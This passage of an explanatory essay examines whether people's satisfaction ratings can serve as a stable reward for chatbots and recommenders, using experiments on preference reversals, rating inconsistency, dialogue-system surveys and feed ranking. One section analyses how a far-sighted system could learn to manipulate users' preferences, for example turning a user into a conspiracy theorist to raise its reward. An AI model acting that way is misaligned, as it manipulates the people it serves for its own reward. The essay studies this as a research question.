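- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets win 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

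A reward model would therefore learn different rewards from the choices and the prices, and neither set of answers is obviously the true one. The choices imply a Bradley–Terry gap of about zero. If we convert the prices into comparisons, the long shot leads by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

Random mistakes don't explain the pattern, because they should produce reversals in both directions. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports the original experiments, in which 173 students judged imaginary bets. They priced the long shot higher 83% of the time when they had chosen the safer bet, but priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time when they had chosen the long shot. In another experiment, 14 students played for real money and had two chances to revise each answer. The figures were 56% and 11%, so real money and the chance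 to revise may have reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prize isn't money, because a price in dollars then has no obvious starting point. When researchers offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

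These answers can cost people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet from him for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the same trades.

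Economists tried hard to make preference reversals disappear. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to rule them out, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, researchers finally eliminated them in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistent choices.

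That result suggests that people can reach consistent preferences with enough practice. But a customer who rates a chatbot inconsistently gets no feedback and faces no penalty, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement. Most of these experiments, however, used bets of nearly equal value, where a small change in attention can reverse the order. One study still found many reversals when the bets differed in value, but none of this evidence suggests that people would prefer a rude, useless reply to a good one if a company worded the question differently.

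### Satisfaction during an experience and afterwards

The timing of the question matters too. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 as the water became slightly warmer but still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, most people chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

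The usual explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Kahneman's work as a reason to doubt that preferences are static, because what people say about an experience can depend on when they say it.

Suppose a customer could rate each of four replies in a support chat as it arrived. In one chat the ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 1, and in another they are 2, 2, 2 and 5. The first chat has the higher average, 3.25 to 2.75, but a customer who mainly remembers the ending would prefer the second. A chatbot trained on the sum of the separate ratings would learn to make the whole chat pleasant, while one trained on a final survey might learn mainly to improve the last message.

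"Satisfaction" can mean how people feel during an experience or how they remember it afterwards. A survey after a chat measures remembered satisfaction, which is probably the better guide to whether the customer will return. But someone who talks to a chatbot for hours each week spends more time in the conversations than remembering them, so moment-by-moment satisfaction seems at least as important. Each meaning could have its own stable function, so this ambiguity doesn't prove that there is no function to learn, but the company would still have to choose which one to train on.

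### How stable are ratings of chatbots?

Besides the evidence from gambles and cold water, there is now some direct evidence from chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of human ratings on 100-point scales in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In one collection, PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20%.

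In 44 of those inconsistent cases, the person rated the same prompt and reply each time. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and answered because the task required it. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The rating may depend on whether the reply seems balanced or evasive to the person at the time.

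Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can represent that as a weak preference. They suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because these contain no preference to represent. Developers cannot tell the two apart in a dataset that records each judgement only once.

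In the other collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Raters in PluriHarms with above-median inconsistency also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other raters did, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If the inconsistency were only random error around a shared value, the two groups should have had similar averages. However, someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which might explain part of the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that removing these raters leads to a better reward model.

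The same figures support the main reply to this argument, which is that many judgements are stable enough to use. In PRISM, 80% of the repeated ratings differed by less than 15 points. In PluriHarms, 70.8% of the ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and they don't propose abandoning RLHF. They recommend repeating some questions later, with different wording, or in a different order. This costs money, but a small sample of repeats would show a company which of its questions get stable answers.

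Raters can answer consistently without measuring what the company intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning every time. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference, but asking raters to explain their scores might.

### When the system changes the person who judges it

Even if a customer's taste would otherwise stay completely stable, a recommender or chatbot that interacts with them every day might change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function, R(s,a), but this model has a family of them, R_θ(s,a), where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the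 outside state and θ, so it can also change the reward function used to evaluate later actions.

For example, suppose a music service can leave a listener's taste alone or gradually change it. The scores are:

| Policy | Score by the original taste | Score by the new taste |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the taste alone | 5 | 5 |
| Change the taste | 2 | 8 |

The service should leave the listener alone if we judge by the original taste, but change them if we judge by the new one, and the listener will agree with the change once it has happened. More data could make all four numbers more accurate but wouldn't settle which column to use. Averaging the columns gives 5 for both policies, and giving one column more weight means deciding whose taste matters more.

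We could instead judge each moment by the listener's taste at the time. Suppose the scores are per day and the taste changes after the first day. Over n days, leaving the taste alone earns 5n and changing it earns 2 + 8(n − 1). The totals are equal over two days, and changing the taste earns more over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can switch once, permanently, from one reward function to another. If the best long-run average reward is higher with the switch than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

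Their own example is Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present taste, and doing nothing scores 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, by whose taste showing more scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. If the system stops, Bob returns to his original state of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging what the system should do. The table shows their advice when Bob starts out uninterested and the system interacts with him at least three times:

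| Standard | Whose taste judges each action | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at that moment | Show conspiracies |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Show conspiracies |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | The taste Bob would have had without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that moment, but the system must not alter how his taste develops | Do nothing |
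| Myopic | Bob's at that moment, ignoring everything later | Do nothing |
| Privileged | One taste that the designer selects as correct | Depends on the selection |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible taste must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Bob and to Diana, whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired and lying on the sofa looking at her phone, she doesn't want a nudge, but once she is exercising, she is glad of it and wants more. Most people would presumably want the system to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Either the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or the trainer doesn't nudge Diana.

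The numbers leave out facts that could matter, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description could distinguish the two cases. But it would have to include facts about which changes are good for people, and those can't come from scores that Bob or Diana give in one state of mind or the other. If the company asked Diana whether she wants nudges, her answer would depend on her state of mind at the time.

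Each standard also fails in some other case. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the initial standard keeps him that way. Under the same standard, if Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, the system encourages him to become one and continues to do so even after he finds that the life makes him miserable. The myopic standard can favour clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. The unambiguous improvement standard is safer but often allows nothing. In the music example, it forbids changing the listener's taste because the score by the original taste would fall from 5 to 2, though it would allow the change if that score rose to 6.

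These examples show that each standard can go wrong, but not how often. The numbers are invented, and real people may be harder to change than Bob. Finding out whether trained chatbots manipulate users requires experiments.

Adding the person's state of mind, θ, to the recorded state helped when an evaluator's mood or history was missing. Here it lets the company write a single function R(s,θ,a), but the company must still decide whether to evaluate today's action using today's θ. Doing so gives the real-time standard, under which the company should show Bob conspiracies.

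### Fixing a standard by decision

A company can respond by choosing a standard and training on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always mathematically possible. Once the company decides how to score a complete history, including the person's changes of mind, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward function, although the state may have to include everything that has happened so far. The company then has a function to learn, but that function comes from its own decision and was not discovered in the data.

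Developers already make such decisions, perhaps without noticing. A recommender that maximises total clicks comes close to the real-time standard, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual form of RLHF to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes a broader claim about these decisions in her talk *Assumptions of Making Things Computable* (2021). She starts from three propositions: things that matter are not computable, people can make them computable anyway, and they can do so in different ways, and the differences matter.

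This applies even when everyone agrees on the ratings. Suppose ten customers rate each of two replies. The first reply gets six 5s and four 1s, and the second gets five 4s and five 3s. If the company measures satisfaction by the average rating, the second reply wins by 3.5 to 3.4. If it measures the share of customers who gave a 4 or a 5, the first wins by 60% to 50%. A chatbot trained on the share would learn to favour replies like the first, which satisfies one more customer but leaves four very dissatisfied. Both are reasonable measures of customer satisfaction, and the ratings don't determine which one to use.

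Hildebrandt adds that the number can replace what it was supposed to represent, so that people begin to treat whatever it measures as the goal. Choosing the number is therefore a political decision, in which the people it affects should take part. The slides contain little argument for these claims. The first proposition seems too strong if it means that no program could reproduce a person's ratings, since one customer's possible ratings form a finite table. The third proposition doesn't depend on the first, because being able to predict every rating would not determine whether the company ought to care about the average or the share.

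### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that somebody must choose a target, but argue that it shouldn't be people's preferences. One of their reasons is that people form preferences by weighing reasons and values, and a preference shows only the outcome. Suppose two customers prefer a refund to a replacement, one because they need the money and the other because they no longer trust the product. Their choices are identical in a reward model's training data, but if the company offers a replacement from another brand, perhaps only the second customer would want it.

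They also argue that people can't always rank two options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding £10 to one should make it the preferred choice, but it probably wouldn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Such preferences violate the completeness condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

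Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training a system to meet the standards appropriate to its role, just as we expect a doctor to follow medical standards and not only please the patient. They suggest holding a general assistant to the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what people want, leaves hard choices to them, and lets their values develop without manipulating them. They also argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards. Such an assistant might nudge Diana if she had asked it to help her exercise, but it wouldn't try to convert Bob.

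They point out that RLHF often works this way already. Developers ask raters whether an answer is truthful or follows the instructions, not whether they personally enjoyed it. The ratings are then evidence of how well the answer meets a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

This changes what counts as a mistake. Nobody can say whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 if the target is personal taste, but if the target is a standard for greetings, at least one of those ratings is wrong, and the company can train its raters to agree. The proposal still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a particular nudge was helpful or manipulative, and that judgement may be as unstable as the ones it replaces. Even a clear, widely accepted standard can leave a customer unhappy, which matters if the company wanted to know about satisfaction.

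Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another and a single number can represent the result well enough. A chatbot that deals with late parcels is probably one of these settings. Their argument against numerical rewards is stronger for an assistant that helps someone for years with their work, health and friendships, because it is likely to face options that can't be compared and values that change, and it may cause some of those changes.

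### Separating what people want from how they err

Even if a customer has a fixed reward function, a company would still have to infer it from the customer's behaviour, and people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a person's reward function from their mistakes.

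They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If π is the observed behaviour, the only requirement is that p(R) = π. Suppose a customer takes the refund every time a chatbot offers a choice between a refund and a voucher. At least three explanations fit:

- The customer wants refunds and always picks what they want.
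- The customer wants vouchers and always picks what they want least.
- The customer wants neither and takes refunds out of habit.

All three always predict the same choices, so watching the person for longer won't help distinguish them. The same is true of any other behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces what the person did.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The explanation in which the customer wants the opposite and picks the worst option is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. The explanation by habit is also very short. A realistic account of human error is much longer, since it has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant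 number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore favours one in which people want nothing, or one in which they never make mistakes.

The proof covers the short explanations and assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts must be longer, citing the number and variety of known biases as support.

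The result also applies to asking customers what they want, because answering is behaviour too. In principle, "I want a refund" could come from someone who always says the opposite of what they mean. Nobody would take this possibility seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann use that in their reply to their own result. People routinely judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer the rest.

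Developers' methods already contain assumptions of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the option they value more at least half the time, which excludes the customer who always picks the worst one. It also treats mistakes as random, whereas the gamblers' reversals went mostly in one direction. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that developers need models of feedback that vary with person and context and change over time. They report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

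Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program could then assign a higher probability of error to hard or hurried decisions and give more weight to decisions people made slowly. This assumption seems modest, and a company could partly test it by asking some customers for a quick rating and then a considered one. If the two differed, though, the data would not show which was mistaken. The company would treat the quick rating as the mistake because it had already assumed that careful thought brings people closer to what they want.

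## Whether satisfaction surveys measure what users value

A company needs some record of what people think, whichever of the four views it holds. A reward model has to learn from somebody's answers, and whoever writes a rubric should check that people like the replies that meet it. A company that doubts whether its customers have settled opinions still has to choose what to ask them. The most direct record is a survey, which in practice usually means quick answers from a small minority of users.

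A survey answer has to be converted into a reward before it can be used for training. Suppose the parcel company surveys one chat in ten, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a customer gives a 2 to a chat that contained four replies. The company has to decide how much reward a 2 is worth and which of the four replies should receive it. It also has to decide what to do about the customers it didn't ask and those who closed the survey without answering.

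### Fitting a formula to callers' answers

Researchers working on telephone dialogue systems faced these problems in the 1990s. Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems that gave out train times. One checked each detail with a yes-or-no question and made fewer mistakes, but its calls were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether accuracy or speed mattered more.

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed using callers' survey answers to settle such questions. Their formula scores a call by its success minus its costs:

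Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures how well the system and the caller exchanged the necessary details, such as the destination, corrected for chance. If they got 79.5% of the details right and chance would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Each cᵢ measures effort or inefficiency in the call, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing a misunderstanding. The function N converts each quantity to the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that the formula can combine seconds with counts. Linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that bring the formula closest to callers' reported satisfaction.

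Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with 16 invented callers. The fitted formula was 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs), which explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The less accurate system scored higher because its callers spent less time on repairs. Since the data were invented, the 92% figure is not evidence about real callers.

A later experiment gives a more realistic figure. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, studied ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. After each of 219 calls, callers answered nine questions, such as whether ELVIS had understood them and whether they would use it regularly. Walker converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added them up. The fitted formula was:

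Performance = 0.27 × task completed + 0.54 × speech recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

The fitted model explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much on calls not used to fit it. The rest presumably came from things ELVIS didn't log and from differences between callers. "Task completed" was the caller's own opinion of whether the task was done, because earlier work had found that this predicted satisfaction better than an objective check did.

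The weight on rejections, the times ELVIS told callers it hadn't understood them, looks odd because more rejections went with higher satisfaction when the other factors were equal. Perhaps callers preferred repeating themselves to hearing the wrong message. But the formula would also give a higher score to a system that falsely reported it hadn't understood.

Once a company has the weights, it can score new calls without surveying anyone, but this assumes that the weights still apply. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when a formula fitted to one system was applied to others, its accuracy in predicting satisfaction varied widely, and that the method couldn't distinguish between groups of users. Everyone in the ELVIS study was a beginner, and Walker warned that the formula might change as callers gained experience.

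### Which action earned the answer?

Walker used the formula's score as a reward. ELVIS chose whether to lead callers with questions or wait for instructions, how to summarise a mailbox, and how to present several matching messages. Only the final state of each call received a reward. A program then worked backwards from there, valuing each action by the states it tended to lead to.

Suppose chats that end with the parcel located average 4.5 in the survey and other chats average 2. If opening by asking for the order number leads to a located parcel 60% of the time, the expected rating after that opening is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.5. For an opening that succeeds 30% of the time, it is 2.75. The company can compare the openings even though no customer rated either of them. But the recorded states must distinguish the two paths, because if both openings lead to the same next state, working backwards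 gives them the same value.

ELVIS learned to lead callers with questions, to read the first matching message immediately and, in most situations, to give the shorter kind of summary. Six new callers then made 18 calls, and their average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 during training. The difference was only just statistically significant. The training average included both calls in which ELVIS waited for instructions, which averaged 25.0, and calls in which it led with questions, which averaged 28.9. Learning may therefore have added less than the full 4.2-point difference.

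Satisfaction was still a more useful reward here than task completion. Callers could complete the tasks with any of the strategies, so a reward for completion, as Walker points out, would have shown no difference between the strategies.

*Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* (Liang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2021) estimates how each turn in a chat affects satisfaction, without needing labels for individual turns. It uses 1,294 customer-service chats, each with a single label of satisfied or dissatisfied. The model gives every turn a positive or negative increment, and the sum is the score for the chat. In training, the model scores one satisfied and one dissatisfied chat, and receives a reward of +1 if the satisfied chat has the higher total and −1 if it doesn't.

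On complete chats, the model ranked a satisfied customer above a dissatisfied one about 86% of the time. It was built to decide which customers most needed a human agent, which requires only a correct ranking. The labels can't confirm that the increment for each reply is right, because many different sets of increments add up to the same total. If the increments for four replies add up to −2, one reply or all four could be at fault.

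### Satisfaction in place of task success

Task success can serve as a reward only when the caller's goal is known, as it is in simulations and tests with paid users but rarely with the public. In *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues replaced task success with an estimate of user satisfaction that doesn't depend on the caller's goal.

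Three experts rated every turn of 200 calls to a bus information line from 1 to 5, and the middle rating became the label. The researchers used experts rather than callers because callers' ratings vary so much. They then trained a model to predict the label from 16 features of the conversation, such as whether the system had repeated a question and how confident the speech recogniser was. The model's estimate was within one point of the label 89% of the time.

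For a call of T turns with a final estimated quality of q, the two rewards were:

- Success reward: 20 if the call succeeded and 0 otherwise, minus T.
- Satisfaction reward: 5 × (q − 1) − T.

Two of the researchers' example calls show how the success and satisfaction rewards differ. In the first, the system greeted the caller twice and asked about prices three times before naming a restaurant on the seventh turn. In the second, the system took six turns and repeated itself less. Both calls succeeded, so their success rewards are 13 and 14. Their estimated quality was 1 and 4, which makes their satisfaction rewards −7 and 9.

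Ultes and colleagues trained systems on simulated callers for six search tasks, none of them about buses. The table gives the results when the simulation garbled 15% of what callers meant:

| Task | Success: trained on success | Success: trained on satisfaction | Quality: trained on success | Quality: trained on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 86% | 85% | 3.51 | 3.76 |
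| Cambridge hotels | 79% | 66% | 2.69 | 3.21 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 58% | 65% | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco hotels | 71% | 67% | 2.61 | 3.07 |
| Laptops | 59% | 63% | 2.12 | 2.97 |
| Televisions | 85% | 78% | 2.85 | 3.44 |

The researchers also tested error rates of 0% and 30%. Estimated quality was higher with the satisfaction reward in all 18 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. Success differed significantly in only four combinations, but it was lower with the satisfaction reward in all four.

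The rise in quality is weak evidence on its own, because the same model supplied both the reward and the measurement, and simulated callers can't be satisfied. The researchers therefore trained systems on calls with paid human testers looking for a restaurant in Cambridge. They asked testers, "How satisfied are you with the interaction?", and used the answers as a third reward. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Testers were slightly more satisfied with systems trained on the estimated reward or on testers' answers than with those trained on the success reward. The trial covered one easy task, with two training runs per reward.

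*On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker) reports an earlier simulation of the bus line, in which the success rate was 56.3% with a satisfaction reward and 45.4% with a success reward, a difference that could be due to chance. So satisfaction can often replace success as the reward when the caller's goal is unknown, but a company that knows the goal has reason to keep checking whether the caller achieved it.

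### Filling in the answers nobody gave

Users of a recommender system answer surveys about very few of its choices. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google developed a method for this situation on a large commercial platform. They had presented an earlier version in 2021, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. The platform showed surveys uniformly to all users and asked them to rate one item from their recent history from 1 to 5. About 2% responded, and only one in several thousand interactions had an answer.

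The researchers wanted survey answers because behaviour was a poor substitute for them. In more than two million interactions that had a survey rating, people tended to get further through items they rated highly, but items they had got equally far through could have very different ratings. For example, someone may watch a misleading video to the end to find out whether it delivers what it promised.

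Their system has two parts that share a description of the user and the item. The policy chooses what to recommend. The imputation network, which fills in missing answers, predicts the probability that the user would have given the item a 4 or 5. Training works as follows:

1. A neural network summarises the user's history and present context, such as the time of day and the device.
2. For the few items with a survey answer, the imputation network compares its prediction with the answer and adjusts itself. It can't alter the shared description, which the policy learns from much more plentiful data.
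3. For every item in the user's history, answered or not, the imputation network predicts satisfaction.
4. A program multiplies the engagement reward, based on behaviour such as time spent, by the predicted satisfaction.
5. The policy becomes more likely to choose items that led to high rewards, including discounted later rewards.

The history came from older versions of the recommender, so the last step also corrects for this. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose an item, that example counts double.

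Most survey answers were favourable, so a model could score well by predicting that every user was satisfied. The researchers therefore gave each unfavourable answer three or five times the weight of a favourable one, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of favourable and unfavourable answers. They trained the policy on engagement alone until the imputation network was accurate enough to use.

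In live tests, multiplying engagement by the raw probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. The researchers got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever the probability was below 0.75. Suppose a user watches one video for 10 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.7, and another for 6 minutes with a prediction of 0.9. Simple multiplication gives rewards of 7 and 5.4, so the longer video still gets the higher reward. With the threshold, the rewards are 0 and 5.4.

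The live experiment ran for more than a month and compared this reward with one based on engagement alone:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| 5-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| 1-star and 2-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfied engagement | −0.93% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The researchers' main test used two engagement measures that depend on a second model, which also predicts survey answers. This model has a different design from the imputation network, but both could have the same error if the people who answer surveys differ from other users. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are more reassuring, because the imputation network never trained on them. All the effects are small, perhaps because the new reward changed only one of several programs that nominated items, and a separate program made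 the final selection.

### The people who don't answer

The people who answer a survey aren't a random sample, even if the survey was sent to one. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) cites average response rates of 4.4% for postal surveys and 0.75% for online surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few of the unpaid volunteers who read news through a recommender completed its weekly surveys, though its developers had tried to keep them short.

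A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the users who don't answer are similar to those who do. But Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that people are more likely to answer about items they loved, which would help explain why most of the answers were favourable.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok tries to correct for some users being less likely to answer surveys than others. One model predicts what a user would answer, and another predicts whether the user would answer at all. The number of surveys the user has already completed is one of the second model's most useful inputs. TikTok then weights each answer by 1 divided by the predicted probability of answering, so answers from people who rarely respond count for more.

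Suppose a platform surveys 200 keen users and 800 casual ones about a video. Of the keen users, 10% answer, and 16 of those 20 like the video. Only 1% of the casual users answer, and 4 of those 8 like it. The raw approval rate is 20/28, or 71%. Weighting corrects for the different response rates by counting each keen user's answer as 10 and each casual user's as 100. This gives casual users 80% of the total weight, the same as their share of the people surveyed, and approval falls to (160 + 400)/1,000, or 56%.

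This works only if the model accounts for what makes people answer. Suppose half of the casual users like a video, but those who like it are twice as likely to respond. Two thirds of their answers will then be favourable. If nothing else in the records distinguishes those who like the video from those who don't, every casual user gets the same weight and the error remains. To detect it, the company would have to get answers from people who normally don't respond, perhaps by paying a random sample of them.

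TikTok adds the predicted survey answers to each video's ranking score, alongside predicted likes and follows. After launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey complaints about inappropriate videos by 2.06%. This is good evidence that the predictions help remove videos people object to. It doesn't show that the weighted answers match what users who don't answer surveys think, because those users may not press "report" either.

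### What the question measures

Even complete and honest answers depend on the question. Researchers at Meta compared three questions about videos in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They collected between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, from separate groups of users:

- Was this video worth your time?
- To what extent does this video match your interests?
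- How likely or unlikely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this?

The survey appeared immediately after a video, whether the user had watched or skipped it, and users could always decline it. The researchers weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the wider population in age, region and activity.

They then used the answers to predict whether each user would come back and watch videos the next day. A model without survey answers already knew the user's past and same-day behaviour. The table shows how often each version was right:

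| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "match your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Within types of content, its average answers correlated fairly well with those to the other two questions, at 0.63 and 0.58. Yet a company that chose the "worth your time" question because it wanted users to come back would have learned almost nothing about whether they would return.

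The question about returning may not be the best measure of satisfaction. People can return to something out of habit and regret it, or get exactly what they needed and have no reason to return, like a customer who no longer needs a chatbot once their parcel arrives. The question also mentions the platform, so some people may have answered based on how much they use it rather than what they thought of the video. That could explain why one answer about one video improved the prediction by five percentage points.

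Bakhshi and colleagues also tested a ranking system that promoted videos likely to get a favourable answer and demoted those likely to get an unfavourable one. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers say neither this test nor the next-day predictions establishes longer-term value to users.

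The question about interests has been more useful in practice than its row in the table suggests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta used it to rank short videos. Meta first checked its older rules for guessing users' interests against survey answers, and users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered a match, up from 45.4%.

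Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, although answers to this question hadn't helped Bakhshi and colleagues predict who would return. The two results are compatible, because one answer may be a poor predictor of whether a person will return even if thousands of better-chosen videos gradually make the service more attractive.

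The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. A survey straight after a video records a reaction before it fades, whereas ELVIS's callers judged a whole call from memory, and remembered satisfaction can differ from satisfaction at the time. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* recommends surveys inside a product for collecting feedback during use, and email for longer questionnaires, although email gets fewer responses. Neither kind of survey shows whether people would give the same answer after thinking about it for a week.

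### What people engage with and what they say they want

Satisfaction surveys are worth running only if they add information that clicks don't provide. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

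In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the other the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. They also reported the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel and, for political tweets, whether it attacked the other side.

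People wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average one would be angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side.

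The researchers then built a third feed from the survey answers. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

The feed ranked by users' survey answers became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking tweets this way might make people's feeds more pleasant and also show them less disagreement.

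Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced people's exposure to members of their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement. They took this as evidence that engagement reflects quick, automatic bias. Milli and colleagues later found the opposite pattern for political groups, which suggests that people may favour their own political side even when they stop to think.

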